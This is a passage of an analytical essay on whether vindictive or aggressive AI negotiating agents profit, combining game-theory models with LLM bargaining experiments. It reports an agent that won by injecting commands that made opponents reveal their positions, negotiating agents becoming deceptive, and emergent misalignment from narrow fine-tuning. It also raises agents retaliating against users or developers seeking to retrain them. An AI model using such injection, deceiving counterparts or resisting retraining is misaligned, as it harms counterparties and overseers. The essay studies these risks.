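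This makes faking very attractive. When the other side gives way, a fake and a truly vindictive agent both get 7. When the other side insists, the fake settles for 5, while the real one fights and gets −4. The fake also avoids the installation cost. If nobody can tell the two apart, every principal would rather fake, so true claims become rarer until they make up less than 22% of all claims. Plain agents then have no reason to give way to anyone, so the disposition wins nothing and the race ends.

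A way of catching fakes could make the real disposition worth installing again. Suppose others catch a fake with probability *e* and give way to any agent they have not caught. A caught fake has to settle for 5. Against plain agents, a fake then earns 7 − 2*e* on average and a truly vindictive agent earns 7 − *k*. The real disposition is the better choice only if *k* is less than 2*e*, so the harder fakes are to catch, the smaller *k* has to be. If others catch one fake in ten, a principal should install the real disposition only if it lowers the agent's payoff by less than 0.2 units.

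The original ultimatum game leads to a similar conclusion. Poulsen found that selection removes tough responders if proposers can't see which responders are tough. *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game* studies what happens when proposers may learn the smallest offer each responder will accept. Responders end up with a larger share when proposers are more likely to get correct information and pay less for it. Each proposer wants this information, but proposers as a group do worse in the long run when it is available.

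The first purchasing agent has to know about the second's disposition to avoid losing the order, so it benefits from inspecting the second agent. But if no purchasing agent could inspect another, nobody would gain by installing the disposition, and the first company could keep $90,000 instead of $50,000. Companies that face vindictive agents therefore have their own dilemma, because inspection protects each of them but also makes vindictiveness profitable.

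This complicates efforts to make AI agents more transparent. Hammond and colleagues hope that agents might learn to trust one another by reading each other's code or running copies of each other in simulated situations, although these methods have yet to find practical applications. Such inspection could confirm an agent's threats as well as its promises. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that reputation systems can also make both credible. They add that an agent building a reputation for threats that disadvantage it must accept the resulting losses and escape punishment for the threats, which may make this a poor strategy in many cases.

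### How much do others need to see?

Preferences don't have to be fully visible to affect how others behave. Economists disagree about how much visibility is enough, and some of their results suggest that visibility can undermine harmful dispositions as well as support them.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied a population in which any preferences can arise. According to Heller and Mohlin's summary, only efficient outcomes can be stable if players see each other's preferences perfectly, or with a high enough probability. This is because cooperative newcomers can use the secret handshake to gradually replace a population that wastes value. Universal spite survived in the duopoly even though every agent's disposition was visible, but there each agent could choose only how much weight to put on its rival's profit. With a wider choice of dispositions, visibility might help agents escape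 universal spite.

Mutual aggression in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player would lose by changing its action alone. Dekel and colleagues found that such an equilibrium may become unstable if players learn the other's exact preferences, even very rarely.

However, the signal must be informative. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if a signal reveals almost nothing, all strict Nash equilibria are stable no matter how often players receive it. For AI agents, an occasional reliable inspection of the model could therefore matter more than a threatening tone in every message, because any agent can imitate the tone.

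Heifetz and colleagues offer the main reply to the claim that a hidden disposition wins no concessions. They give an example in which dispositions survive imperfect observation, but they could not turn it into a general theorem. When players are unsure what others want, each has to act on its beliefs about them, and the resulting game usually has many equilibria very close together. A disposition might help its owner in one equilibrium and harm it in a nearby one. They avoided this problem by choosing an example with a single equilibrium. The example therefore shows that dispositions can survive when they are only partly visible, but not that they usually do.

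All of these models fix how visible preferences are to others. In Heller and Mohlin's model, the ability to deceive evolves along with preferences. Each agent has a level of sophistication, and when two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other about what it wants and what it will do. Otherwise, the agents see each other's preferences. More sophisticated agents have a larger amount deducted from their payoffs.

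For almost all games, Heller and Mohlin find that only outcomes with the highest total payoff can be stable. If the game also has an action that can hold an opponent below that payoff, such an outcome is stable as long as no agent could depart from it alone and gain more than the effective cost of deception. Sophistication reduces an agent's payoff, and the effective cost is the smallest value, across all levels of sophistication, of that reduction divided by the chance that an agent at that level deceives one at the lowest level.

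In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start, when both players hold back, either could gain 0.5 by pushing. Suppose the only way to deceive is to acquire a level of sophistication that works half the time. If it costs 0.3, the effective cost is 0.6, which is more than the gain, so cooperation is stable. If it costs 0.2, the effective cost is only 0.4 and cooperation breaks down. No other state is stable either, so the population never settles.

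The cooperative agents in Heller and Mohlin's proof are close to vindictive. They want to take a harmful action against anyone who departs from the efficient action, so newcomers can't profit by openly taking advantage of them. Their fairness standards don't clash because they all have the same one. An arms race in deception doesn't persist either, because sophistication brings no benefit when everyone takes the same action. Every agent in the stable population therefore has the lowest level of sophistication.

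These hopeful results depend heavily on agents being able to see each other's preferences whenever neither manages to deceive the other, and AI agents may not be able to do that. It is also uncertain how much effort deception takes. *Used Car Salesbots?* suggests that it could take little, since training for profit made agents less honest without anyone asking for it. But the same study found that a routine AI judge could detect the deception, and if deception often fails, each success takes more effort. A counterpart in the middle of a negotiation may have less evidence than such a judge.

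Who installs a disposition probably affects how visible it is. If a developer trains vindictiveness into a model that thousands of companies use, others can learn about it by dealing with the model repeatedly or paying for access and testing it. No single customer can easily remove it, so threats based on it are fairly credible. A race therefore seems more plausible between developers of widely used models than between individual users, whose private instructions nobody else can see. But even a careful test of the public model reveals little about instructions a user has added, and as Hammond and colleagues warn, someone who claims to be running one agent may be running another.

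## What have experiments with AI agents found?

The dilemma depends on three claims that experiments can test. The first is that a tough or vengeful agent earns its principal more than an ordinary agent would against an ordinary opponent. The second is that two tough agents earn less than two ordinary ones. The third is that the trait spreads, because principals choose it, copy whoever earns the most, or abandon agents that lack it.

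Researchers have tested all three claims on agents built from language models, mostly by telling the agents to be aggressive, angry, dominant or selfish. So far they have found good evidence that two tough agents do badly together, but surprisingly little evidence that one tough agent does well.

### Does toughness pay against an ordinary agent?

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), an early study, introduced a set of bargaining games for language models called NegotiationArena and reported that an agent could win substantially more often by acting aggressively. Pretending to be desperate also worked, so the opponents may have been reacting to any strong display rather than to toughness in particular. The study used GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, and *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) calls its results outdated.

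*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test. The researchers had 253 people write instructions for negotiating agents, all run on GPT-4o-mini. They paired every agent with every other in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance.

When the two sides reached a deal, dominant agents earned more and warm agents earned less, but warm agents reached deals more often. In the lease and job negotiations, where the parties could trade concessions on several issues, this higher deal rate gave warm agents more points overall. Vaccaro and colleagues report no overall gain for dominant agents.

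Counting only completed deals makes a tough agent look more successful than it is. In a hypothetical example, an ordinary agent closes 80% of its negotiations for 5 units each, and a tough one closes 60% for 6 units each. The tough agent gets better deals, but it averages 3.6 units per negotiation, while the ordinary agent averages 4.

The agent that claimed the most value in the competition did so by inserting commands into its messages. The commands made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, and the agent then pressed them whenever their offers fell short of those positions. It ranked in the bottom 4% of all agents on its opponents' ratings of the experience.

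Results from newer models provide no more evidence that tough bargaining helps. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave each of 69 employees $100 and a Claude agent that bought and sold belongings for them without asking for approval. Some employees asked for a friendly negotiator, and others for one that would haggle hard. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. The other two runs used a mix of Opus and the smaller Haiku 4.5.

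Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more on average, which was not significant either. The choice of model made a clearer difference, as Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did.

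This doesn't prove that aggressive instructions are useless. A rough calculation from Anthropic's figures shows that aggressive buyers could still have saved about $3 per purchase, which is a lot when the median price is $12. The employees also chose their own agents' styles, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways. *Agentic Interactions* reports that an agent's results depend heavily on who wrote its instructions, even when the agent knows nothing about that person. Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is somewhat in tension with this work.

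*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) avoided the problem of self-chosen styles by assigning emotions to the agents. Pairs of agents haggled over 350 consumer products, with each agent either neutral or showing one of five emotions. The instructions for anger included responding firmly and resisting aggressive requests for discounts. The study used five older models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1.

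Sellers lowered their prices about twice as fast per round for angry buyers as for neutral ones. But angry buyers reached a deal in only 0.39% of negotiations, compared with 15.33% for neutral buyers, and they rejected the seller outright in 87%. Angry sellers got a higher markup than neutral sellers on the deals they closed (18% over cost, compared with 13%), but they closed only about half as many.

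The bargaining model trained in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* kept its advantage over GPT-5.4 even when sellers insulted it to discourage bargaining. But every seller in that test used insults, so the comparison doesn't show whether insults help sellers.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues studied how agents act rather than how they talk. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and turned the strategies into code. In each round, the two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

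The researchers either asked for the strategies directly, asked the model to criticise and revise its first attempt, or described a realistic situation such as a trade negotiation. The table gives average payoffs per round, with neutral strategies as the ordinary agents.

| Model and request | Neutral against neutral | Aggressive against neutral | Neutral against aggressive | Aggressive against aggressive |
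|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 2.99 | 2.26 | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4o, revised | 2.97 | 2.63 | 2.55 | 2.20 |
| GPT-4o, realistic | 2.93 | 2.35 | 2.12 | 1.65 |
| Claude, direct | 2.98 | 1.44 | 1.47 | 1.56 |
| Claude, revised | 2.50 | 2.04 | 2.01 | 1.87 |
| Claude, realistic | 2.63 | 2.19 | 2.00 | 1.64 |

In every row, an aggressive strategy earned less against a neutral opponent than a neutral strategy would have, but in five of the six rows it beat that opponent. A principal who judged agents by how often they win would pick the aggressive one and earn less. This is another reason to be cautious about NegotiationArena's win rates.

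Aggression did badly here partly because ordinary agents could retaliate with little loss to themselves. The neutral strategies mostly started by cooperating and then copied the opponent's last move. Defecting against a defector earns 1 in that round instead of 0, so they had reason to retaliate even without a desire for revenge. An ordinary agent that receives a single final offer can't retaliate this way, so a vindictive disposition should be most valuable there. The experiment is therefore evidence against aggression in long relationships, but weak evidence about one-off deals.

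### What happens when both sides are tough?

In every row of the table, two parties earned less when both used aggressive strategies than when both used neutral ones, with losses from about a quarter to nearly a half. This is the most consistent result in the experiments, but it isn't enough to show a social dilemma. In four of the six rows, a neutral strategy also did better than an aggressive one against an aggressive opponent, so a party had no reason to choose aggression.

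In the two rows with direct requests, by contrast, the better choice was to match the opponent's strategy, whether aggressive or neutral. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A party gains nothing by being the first to turn aggressive, but it does better to join in if most others already have. A population could therefore get stuck in aggression, even though it would not become aggressive if everyone started out neutral.

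Luca and colleagues also tested every pairing, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal varied enormously:

| | Neutral seller | Angry seller |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral buyer | 16.44% | 7.55% |
| Angry buyer | 0.46% | 0.03% |

The design implies 10,500 negotiations for each pairing, so pairs of neutral agents reached about 1,700 deals and pairs of angry agents reached about three. If each side's anger had reduced deals by the same proportion whether the other side was angry or neutral, pairs of angry agents would have reached about 22.

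These rates are all low partly because the researchers gave the buyer a budget below the seller's cost in half the negotiations. In those negotiations, agents that followed their instructions had to walk away. This affected every pairing equally, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

Almost all of the damage came from the buyer, who had the final say on each offer. An angry buyer facing a neutral seller lost 97% of the deals that a neutral buyer would have made. The experiment shows that anger can destroy deals. But anger hurt the buyer even when the seller was neutral, so it gave the buyer no private advantage for the seller to cancel.

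In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, every agent faced every other, so dominant agents must have met each other. But the main analysis relates each result to the traits of one agent at a time, so it can't show whether two dominant agents did worse together than their separate effects would predict. Anthropic likewise estimated the effect of aggressive instructions separately for sellers and buyers.

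### Does toughness spread?

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early test of selection, in which agents based on Claude stayed more cooperative than the others. In one version, an agent could spend some of its own resources to destroy twice as much of another's. Few other experiments have let AI agents give up resources to punish others. The effect of punishment on cooperation differed between models, and the researchers did not assign any agent a vengeful disposition.

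Willis and colleagues put their aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies into populations of 12. After each tournament, a copy of one player replaced another chosen at random, with higher earners more likely to be copied. This continued until all 12 players had the same attitude.

If attitude made no difference, each of the three attitudes would take over in a third of the runs when it started with a third of the players. Aggression took over in only 13% to 19% of runs with GPT-4o, and in 4% with the strategies that Claude wrote on direct request. Selection mostly removed aggression, as one would expect from the payoffs.

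A mostly aggressive starting population made it much harder for the other attitudes to win. When eight of the 12 players were aggressive, using GPT-4o's direct strategies, aggression took over in 66% of runs. That is almost exactly its starting share, so selection neither helped nor hurt it. This is because an aggressive player and a neutral one both average a payoff of 1.94 per round against that mix of opponents (original calculation). If more of the players were aggressive, aggression would have the advantage.

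Accidents could also help aggressive agents. Willis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 10% chance that each intended action would turn into its opposite. With Claude's revised strategies and equal starting shares, the aggressive attitude took over in 37% of runs, compared with 16% without accidents. The researchers suggest that accidents make it harder to tell whether an opponent is trying to exploit you, so a mildly aggressive player faces less retaliation.

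The models sometimes resisted writing aggressive strategies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused when the story was about academic scientists deciding whether to share their findings, but it stopped refusing when the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

A later study with newer models, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found much stronger pressure towards selfishness. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies that served either the group or the individual. They then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and one of these two kinds of strategy, compared earnings with other users, and tended to copy anyone who earned more.

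The users' agents played three kinds of game. In the public goods game, players can contribute to a fund that doubles the money and divides it among everyone. In the shared risk game, enough players must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the shared resource game, players who take too much destroy what they all depend on. The table shows the populations' final results, with total earnings on a scale from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best possible).

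| Game | Users serving the group, groups of 4 | Total earnings, groups of 4 | Users serving the group, groups of 64 | Total earnings, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Shared risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Group size affects cooperation in the public goods game. A player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperative players, who then earn enough for others to copy them.

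This is the clearest evidence that copying successful users can make everyone worse off, but the trait that spread was selfishness, not vindictiveness. The agents were anonymous and saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not punish a particular offender. The result is more like the predation that vindictive agents might deter than a race between vindictive agents.

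The simulation also represented users with a simple copying rule, whereas real users might think ahead or care about more than money. One participant in Anthropic's experiment wanted a friendly agent because the other traders were coworkers. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, people revised their instructions after practice rounds, but the final ranking also counted how the other side felt about the negotiation, which rewarded them for not being too tough. Neither project shows what people would choose if toughness clearly earned more and nothing else counted.

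### Tough talk is not a commitment

Most of these experiments changed how an agent talked, and its opponent could judge its disposition only from its messages. Any agent can write an angry message, so such a message is not the kind of credible threat Schelling described.

| Study | What the opponent could see | Whether retaliation was costly | Whether both sides ever had the trait | What it tested |
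|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* | Messages | Only a lost deal | The reported gain is for one side's act | Style only |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Messages | Only a lost deal | Yes, but without separate results | Style only |
| Anthropic | Messages | Only a lost deal | Possibly, but without separate results | Style only |
| Luca and colleagues | Messages | Only a lost deal, and often no loss | Yes, in every pairing | Style, including readiness to walk away |
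| Willis and colleagues, Prisoner's Dilemma | Past moves | No, defecting paid more in each round | Yes, in every pairing | Actions fixed in code |
| Willis and colleagues, group games | Number of cooperators | No way to target an offender | Yes, in varying proportions | Selfish actions fixed in code |
| *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* | Traces of past behaviour | Yes, in one version | Nobody assigned it | Strategies that agents wrote themselves |

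The strategies fixed in code come closest to commitments, because a program retaliates even if its author would prefer to stop. But opponents couldn't read the programs, so they couldn't know about the retaliation in advance and avoid provoking it.

Telling an agent to be aggressive may make its threats less believable. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) tested agents in a multiplayer conquest game and found that those told to negotiate aggressively deceived others significantly more than agents without that instruction. If an aggressive agent is more likely to be bluffing, opponents have a reason to ignore its threats.

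None of these experiments gave an agent a lasting motive to take revenge even when doing so left it worse off. A search found no experiments with vengeful negotiating agents, though some may exist.

### An experiment that would settle most of this

Researchers could test the dilemma directly by pairing plain and vindictive agents in all four combinations. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose this kind of design for warmth and dominance, pairing agents at every combination of levels, but report no results. The same method would work for vindictiveness, provided the agents actually have the disposition and don't just talk as if they do.

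The researchers would first have another player cheat each agent in a separate test. The agent could then give up one unit to make the cheater lose three, knowing that nobody else would find out and that the two would never meet again. A vindictive agent should usually do this, unlike a plain one. Any agent that failed this test would be unsuitable for the experiment, even if its messages were fierce.

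The agents would then bargain once over ten units, with the same option to harm the other side afterwards. In half of the negotiations, each agent would see a truthful record of how the other had behaved in the test, and in the rest it would see no record. The researchers would count only material payoffs, minus whatever the agents spent on revenge.

If vindictiveness works as a threat, a vindictive agent whose record is visible should earn more from a plain agent than another plain agent would. Hiding the records should remove that advantage and make fights between the two more common. If the vindictive agent does equally well with its record hidden, something other than a credible threat, perhaps its tone, explains the advantage.

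The results for two vindictive agents would show whether they do worse than two plain agents. Adding the results for mixed pairs would show whether the parties face a Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or neither.

In the ten-unit game described earlier, a fight risk of 2/9 (about 22%) separated the Prisoner's Dilemma from Chicken. If the true risk were 10%, about 80 meetings between vindictive agents would usually be enough to show that it was below 2/9. If it were 20%, it would take about 2,700 (original calculations, for a standard test with 80% power). Language models make that many negotiations practical, but thousands of runs of one model would still provide evidence about only that model. Vaccaro and Curhan warn that an agent's personality may depend on the underlying model, so the experiment should use several.

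The experiment should also vary what the plain agent gets if it walks away. Vaccaro and Curhan cite Sinaceur and Tiedens's research on people, in which anger won concessions only from negotiators with poor alternatives. A vindictive agent might likewise have an advantage over a supplier with one customer but not over a supplier with fifty.

In a final stage, the researchers would recruit people to act as principals and pay them according to their agents' earnings. Each person would see the average payoffs from all four pairings, then choose a plain or vindictive agent without knowing the others' choices. They could switch agents after each round. Some groups would play with visible records and others with hidden ones. If the theory is right, vindictive agents should become common only where records are visible and the risk of a fight is low enough. If they became common even with hidden records,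 people would be choosing them for a reason other than deterrence, such as wanting to see cheats punished.

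## What limits adoption without any agreement?

Even if no rule or treaty forbids vindictive agents, a party may have selfish reasons not to adopt one. Above a certain risk of a fight, a party that faces a vindictive agent does better to keep a plain one. A party that adopts a vindictive agent can also lose trading partners, find copies of its agent fighting each other, or have the agent turn against it. And if other agents won't give way, or don't react to the disposition at all, the party may gain little. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

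### Partners who refuse to deal

In the ten-unit game, every vindictive agent finds someone to deal with. If plain agents instead refuse to deal with a vindictive agent a fraction *r* of the time, and it gets nothing when they refuse, it earns 7(1 − *r*) on average, while a plain agent earns 5. Adopting a vindictive disposition becomes a disadvantage once *r* exceeds 2/7, or about 29%.

Refusal limits adoption much less if the agent can approach someone else. If the time lost to each refusal is worth one unit, adoption is advantageous until two-thirds of the agent's approaches fail. If it is worth 0.1 units, adoption is advantageous until about 95% fail. An AI agent that can contact a hundred suppliers in a minute is probably closer to the second case.

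Plain agents also need a reason to refuse, because one that gives way still gets 3 and should walk away only if it expects more elsewhere. If finding each new partner lowers its payoff by 0.5, it gains by looking for a plain one as long as vindictive agents make up less than 75% of the population. If finding each one lowers its payoff by 1.5, the limit is 25%. Refusal therefore works better against the first few adopters than when most agents are already vindictive. It doesn't help a supplier with only one customer, or work against competitors, whom a company can't choose.

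Wang and Wu (2026) argue more generally, in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, that free choice of partners weeds out wasteful dispositions. In their model, two agents who would both do better together leave their current partners and pair up. Selection then favours whichever preferences earn the most.

One of their examples resembles Chicken. A pair earns the most in total when one agent pushes and gets 4 while the other holds back and gets 2. An agent that cares only about its own payoff will hold back and get 2 when paired with one that always pushes. But two such self-interested agents can leave their partners and take turns pushing with each other, and average 3 each. The self-interested agents therefore all end up with one another, and those that always push can deal only with each other.

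Wang and Wu prove that a type of agent loses out to some rival type if the arrangement that two of its members like best wastes material value. This result counts heavily against strong general spite, because two agents that each care more about the other's losses than about their own gains will jointly prefer the most destructive arrangement they can sustain. It counts less against vindictive agents that share a standard of fairness, since the arrangement they like best may be one where nobody cheats and nothing is wasted.

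Partner choice also protects some agents less well when nobody can see a partner's type. Wang and Wu describe agents that put efficiency first and their own payoff second, and that are stuck holding back for a payoff of 2 while their partners get 4. They would average 3 if they paired with each other, but most of the agents that look like them are of another type, which would push in such a pair. This removes the expected gain from switching, so they stay with their current partners.

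### When agents can choose whom to visit but not who visits them

Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They found that choosing partners can help spite spread. In their simulations, two social agents that meet get 1 each, and a spiteful agent gives up a little of its own payoff to reduce the other's by more. Each of 50 agents picks someone to visit every round and learns from the results, but it can't turn visitors away. Agents occasionally copy others that earn more per meeting.

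Suppose a spiteful agent gives up 0.1 of its own payoff to destroy 0.9 of another agent's. Everyone soon learns to visit social agents, so a lone spiteful agent has no visitors. It meets only the social agent it has chosen and averages 0.9. That social agent has three meetings on average, two with other social agents and one with the spiteful one, for payoffs of 1, 1 and 0.1. It averages 0.7, so it copies the spiteful agent. In the simplified version of the model that Fulker and colleagues solved by hand, spite spreads this way whenever the harm is more than three times what the spiteful agent gives up.

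But the social agent has earned 2.1 in total and the spiteful one only 0.9. When Fulker and colleagues let agents copy those with the highest total payoff instead, spite quickly died out. So whether partner choice restrains spite depends partly on how principals measure their agents' performance. A company that looks at its total profit will notice that a spiteful agent has lost it business, but those lost deals don't count in a leaderboard that ranks negotiating agents by their average result per deal.

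The result also depends on agents having to accept every visitor. That might be true in a public marketplace or during an attack over the internet, but a purchasing agent can usually ignore agents that approach it. Spite can also evolve less easily when the network changes than when it stays fixed. *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (2023) found this under one rule for how strategies spread, though the changes in its model were random rather than chosen by the agents.

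*Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) used a similar network to study a form of Chicken in which stronger agents win fights. The agents learned from their own earnings, not by copying others. When 20 agents met at random and strength mattered enough, the stronger half always fought and the weaker half always yielded. When agents could choose whom to visit, no more than about 20% always fought. The others stopped visiting these bullies and kept to a peaceful convention in which the visitor takes the resource and the host gives way.

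The bullies could still visit others and take what they wanted, so avoiding them did more to limit their numbers than to limit the harm each one did. In another version, strength depended on past earnings. Popular agents grew strong and turned aggressive, then lost their visitors and eventually their strength. A vindictive agent's advantage comes from its threats, not its strength, but it could also lose business if others avoid it.

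*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* reports an experiment in which selfishness, but not cooperation, spread between neighbours when people had more control over whom they were connected to. Yet people in those networks were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did.

### Agents that don't give in

The commitment race that Kokotajlo described depends on some agents giving in to credible threats. If many agents are built to resist, bullying no longer benefits the bully. Suppose that a vindictive agent demands 7 units and attacks anyone who refuses, while a resistant agent never accepts less than half. When they meet they fight, and each loses 4. If the remaining agents are plain, an agent gains from becoming vindictive only if fewer than 2 in 11, or about 18%, are resistant.

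Each party would rather others did the resisting. A plain agent that gives way gets 3, and a resistant one that fights gets −4. Resistance helps its owner only if the bully can see it and decides not to make the demand, so that they split evenly. If the bully can't see it, resistance mostly protects everyone else, much as vengeful investors protected plain ones in Friedman and Singh's model. The share of resistant agents could therefore fall below 18% even if all parties would be better off above it.

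A bully that joined the race might also be unable to back down because it committed itself before learning how many agents would resist. It would then attack resistant agents even though it gains nothing by doing so. A party that expects to meet many such bullies might do better to give way.

Resistance need not be vindictive. In the purchasing example, a resistant agent and a vindictive one would both refuse $10,000 out of $100,000, so the refusal alone doesn't distinguish them. But if losing the order no longer hurt the other company, say because a third party had promised to cover its loss, the vindictive agent would have no motive to refuse, while the resistant agent would still refuse to avoid rewarding the demand. And once the order had fallen through, only the vindictive agent would still give something up to harm the other company.

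A principal who only wants protection has a reason to prefer resistance to vindictiveness, because resistance does less damage when something goes wrong. Two resistant agents with clashing standards of fairness lose their deal, which leaves each 5 units worse off than an even split would. Two vindictive agents that fight lose 9 each.

But an agent that resists exploitation can still demand too much. It needs some rule for what counts as exploitation, and if the rule includes any share below 70%, the agent demands as much as a bully would, even though it doesn't attack. Two agents with that rule never reach a deal, even though neither wishes the other any harm.

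### Copies on both sides

Two companies in a dispute may well use the same AI model, so a developer that makes its model vindictive has customers on both sides of some fights. Suppose the developer cares about its customers' average payoff, and the other side uses the same model in a fraction *m* of its customers' dealings. If all other agents are plain, a vindictive model earns 7(1 − *m*) + (5 − 9*q*)*m* on average, and a plain model earns 5. The vindictive model does better only if *m* is less than 2/(2 + 9*q*).

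If other developers' models are already vindictive, the limit is lower. A vindictive model then earns 5 − 9*q* against everyone. A plain model earns 3 against outsiders and 5 against its own copies, so the plain model becomes more attractive as copies meet more often.

| Fight risk | Adoption pays, if all others are plain, when copies are the other side in less than | Adoption pays, if all others are vindictive, when copies are the other side in less than |
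|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% of dealings | 55% of dealings |
| 20% | 53% of dealings | 10% of dealings |
| 40% | 36% of dealings | Never pays |

If customers meet at random, *m* is the developer's share of the market. At a fight risk of 10%, only a developer with well over half the market has a reason to hold back. This partly offsets the advantage of large developers, who can spread the cost of installing the disposition over more deals. It doesn't restrain users who write the instruction themselves, because they don't care whether the company they beat buys from the same developer.

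These averages ignore that copies tend to make the same mistake at the same time. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows why this matters using a population of copies that must either finish a task or follow a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations the environment rewards the task, and in 20% it rewards the rule. Copies that choose wrongly leave no successors. Each copy does best by always choosing the task, but if they all do so, the line dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. The line grows fastest when 80% of copies choose the task and 20% choose the rule, although each copy is then right only 68% of the time.

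A vindictive model carries the same kind of shared risk that Brennan and colleagues describe, though they do not write about bargaining. If one copy treats a new invoice format as cheating, all the copies probably will, and thousands of customers could find themselves in disputes on the same day. A developer that could withstand that many disputes over a year might not survive them all at once.

However, a developer could avoid this problem by training its model to spare its own copies. If copies always split evenly with each other, a vindictive model does better than a plain one among plain outsiders for any *m* below 1. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, found that this kind of favouritism can make spite more common. Spiteful players in their version of the ultimatum game offer 10% and demand 50%, so they can't normally deal with each other. But some players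 raise their offers and lower their demands when they meet their own type. If they adjust by 15 percentage points, two spiteful players still can't agree, because one offers 25% and the other demands 35%. If they adjust by 25 points, the offer is 35% and the demand is 25%, so they agree. In simulations, the share of spiteful players jumped once the adjustment reached 20 points.

Wang and Wu give another reason to expect such favouritism. When types are hidden, the agents that do best in their model care only about dealings with their own kind, and in those they maximise the pair's total payoff. Such an agent will always risk a dealing in the hope of meeting its own kind, because it doesn't care how dealings with outsiders turn out. These agents aren't spiteful, but an AI model that combined their loyalty with vindictiveness towards everyone else would avoid most of the fights that restrain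 its developer. It would need a reliable way to recognise its copies. Otherwise a rival's plain agent could pose as one and get 5 units instead of 3.

### A trait that turns on its owner

A model trained to punish rivals may also punish its users or its developer. The main evidence that narrow training can have such broad effects comes from research on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example by telling users to electrocute themselves.

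The side effects differ with the training. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They then asked the models questions outside the subject of the training and tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, abuse and hostility to humans in general. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour often misbehaved in different ways. Training on the same prompts with good answers produced almost no misalignment, so the bad answers caused it, not fine-tuning itself. Earlier work the paper cites found that training on insecure code tended to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice led them to recommend harmful things.

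None of the eight behaviours is vindictiveness, so this research bears on it only by analogy. The research makes it plausible that the effects of training an agent to take revenge would spread, but not that they would extend to revenge against users. There is some reason to fear this, because a user who insults the agent, disputes its work or threatens to switch to a competitor looks rather like a rival who has wronged it. A developer who wants to retrain the agent might look like one too.

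A developer could look for vindictiveness before release. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) uses a test in which a user is hostile and a judge decides whether the model stays composed, collapses into distress or lashes out. Insults, mockery and "telling the user off" count as lashing out. The test measures temper more than revenge, since an agent could stay polite while quietly sabotaging the user's work.

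Other findings suggest that a careful developer could avoid many side effects, which would make them less of a restraint on adoption. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Emergent misalignment appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the task. When they trained models on medical data, stopping early avoided a spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. But misalignment was harder to separate from the task when the training was close in meaning to the behaviour that went wrong. Training an agent to take revenge on rivals seems close in this way to taking revenge on rude users.

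Developers may also be able to predict where problems will appear. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helps predict how badly it will answer that question afterwards.

A less agreeable character also does not always make a model more harmful. In an example from *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model trained to be warm cheerfully went along with a request for ways to torture someone. A model trained with a less agreeable persona did not provide any, and still sounded friendly. One example is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that every hard trait leads to broader harm.

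Side effects can stop adoption if they are frequent or costly enough. A vindictive agent earns 2 units more per dealing than a plain one when everyone else is plain. If each incident in which it harms its own user costs 9 units, adoption is profitable as long as such incidents occur in fewer than 22% of dealings. If each costs 200 units, because of lawsuits and lost customers, they have to occur in fewer than 1%. This restrains only a developer that knows about the risk and has to pay for the harm. A user who asks an existing agent to retaliate takes on much less of this risk, since an instruction doesn't change the model's training.

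### Others may hardly react

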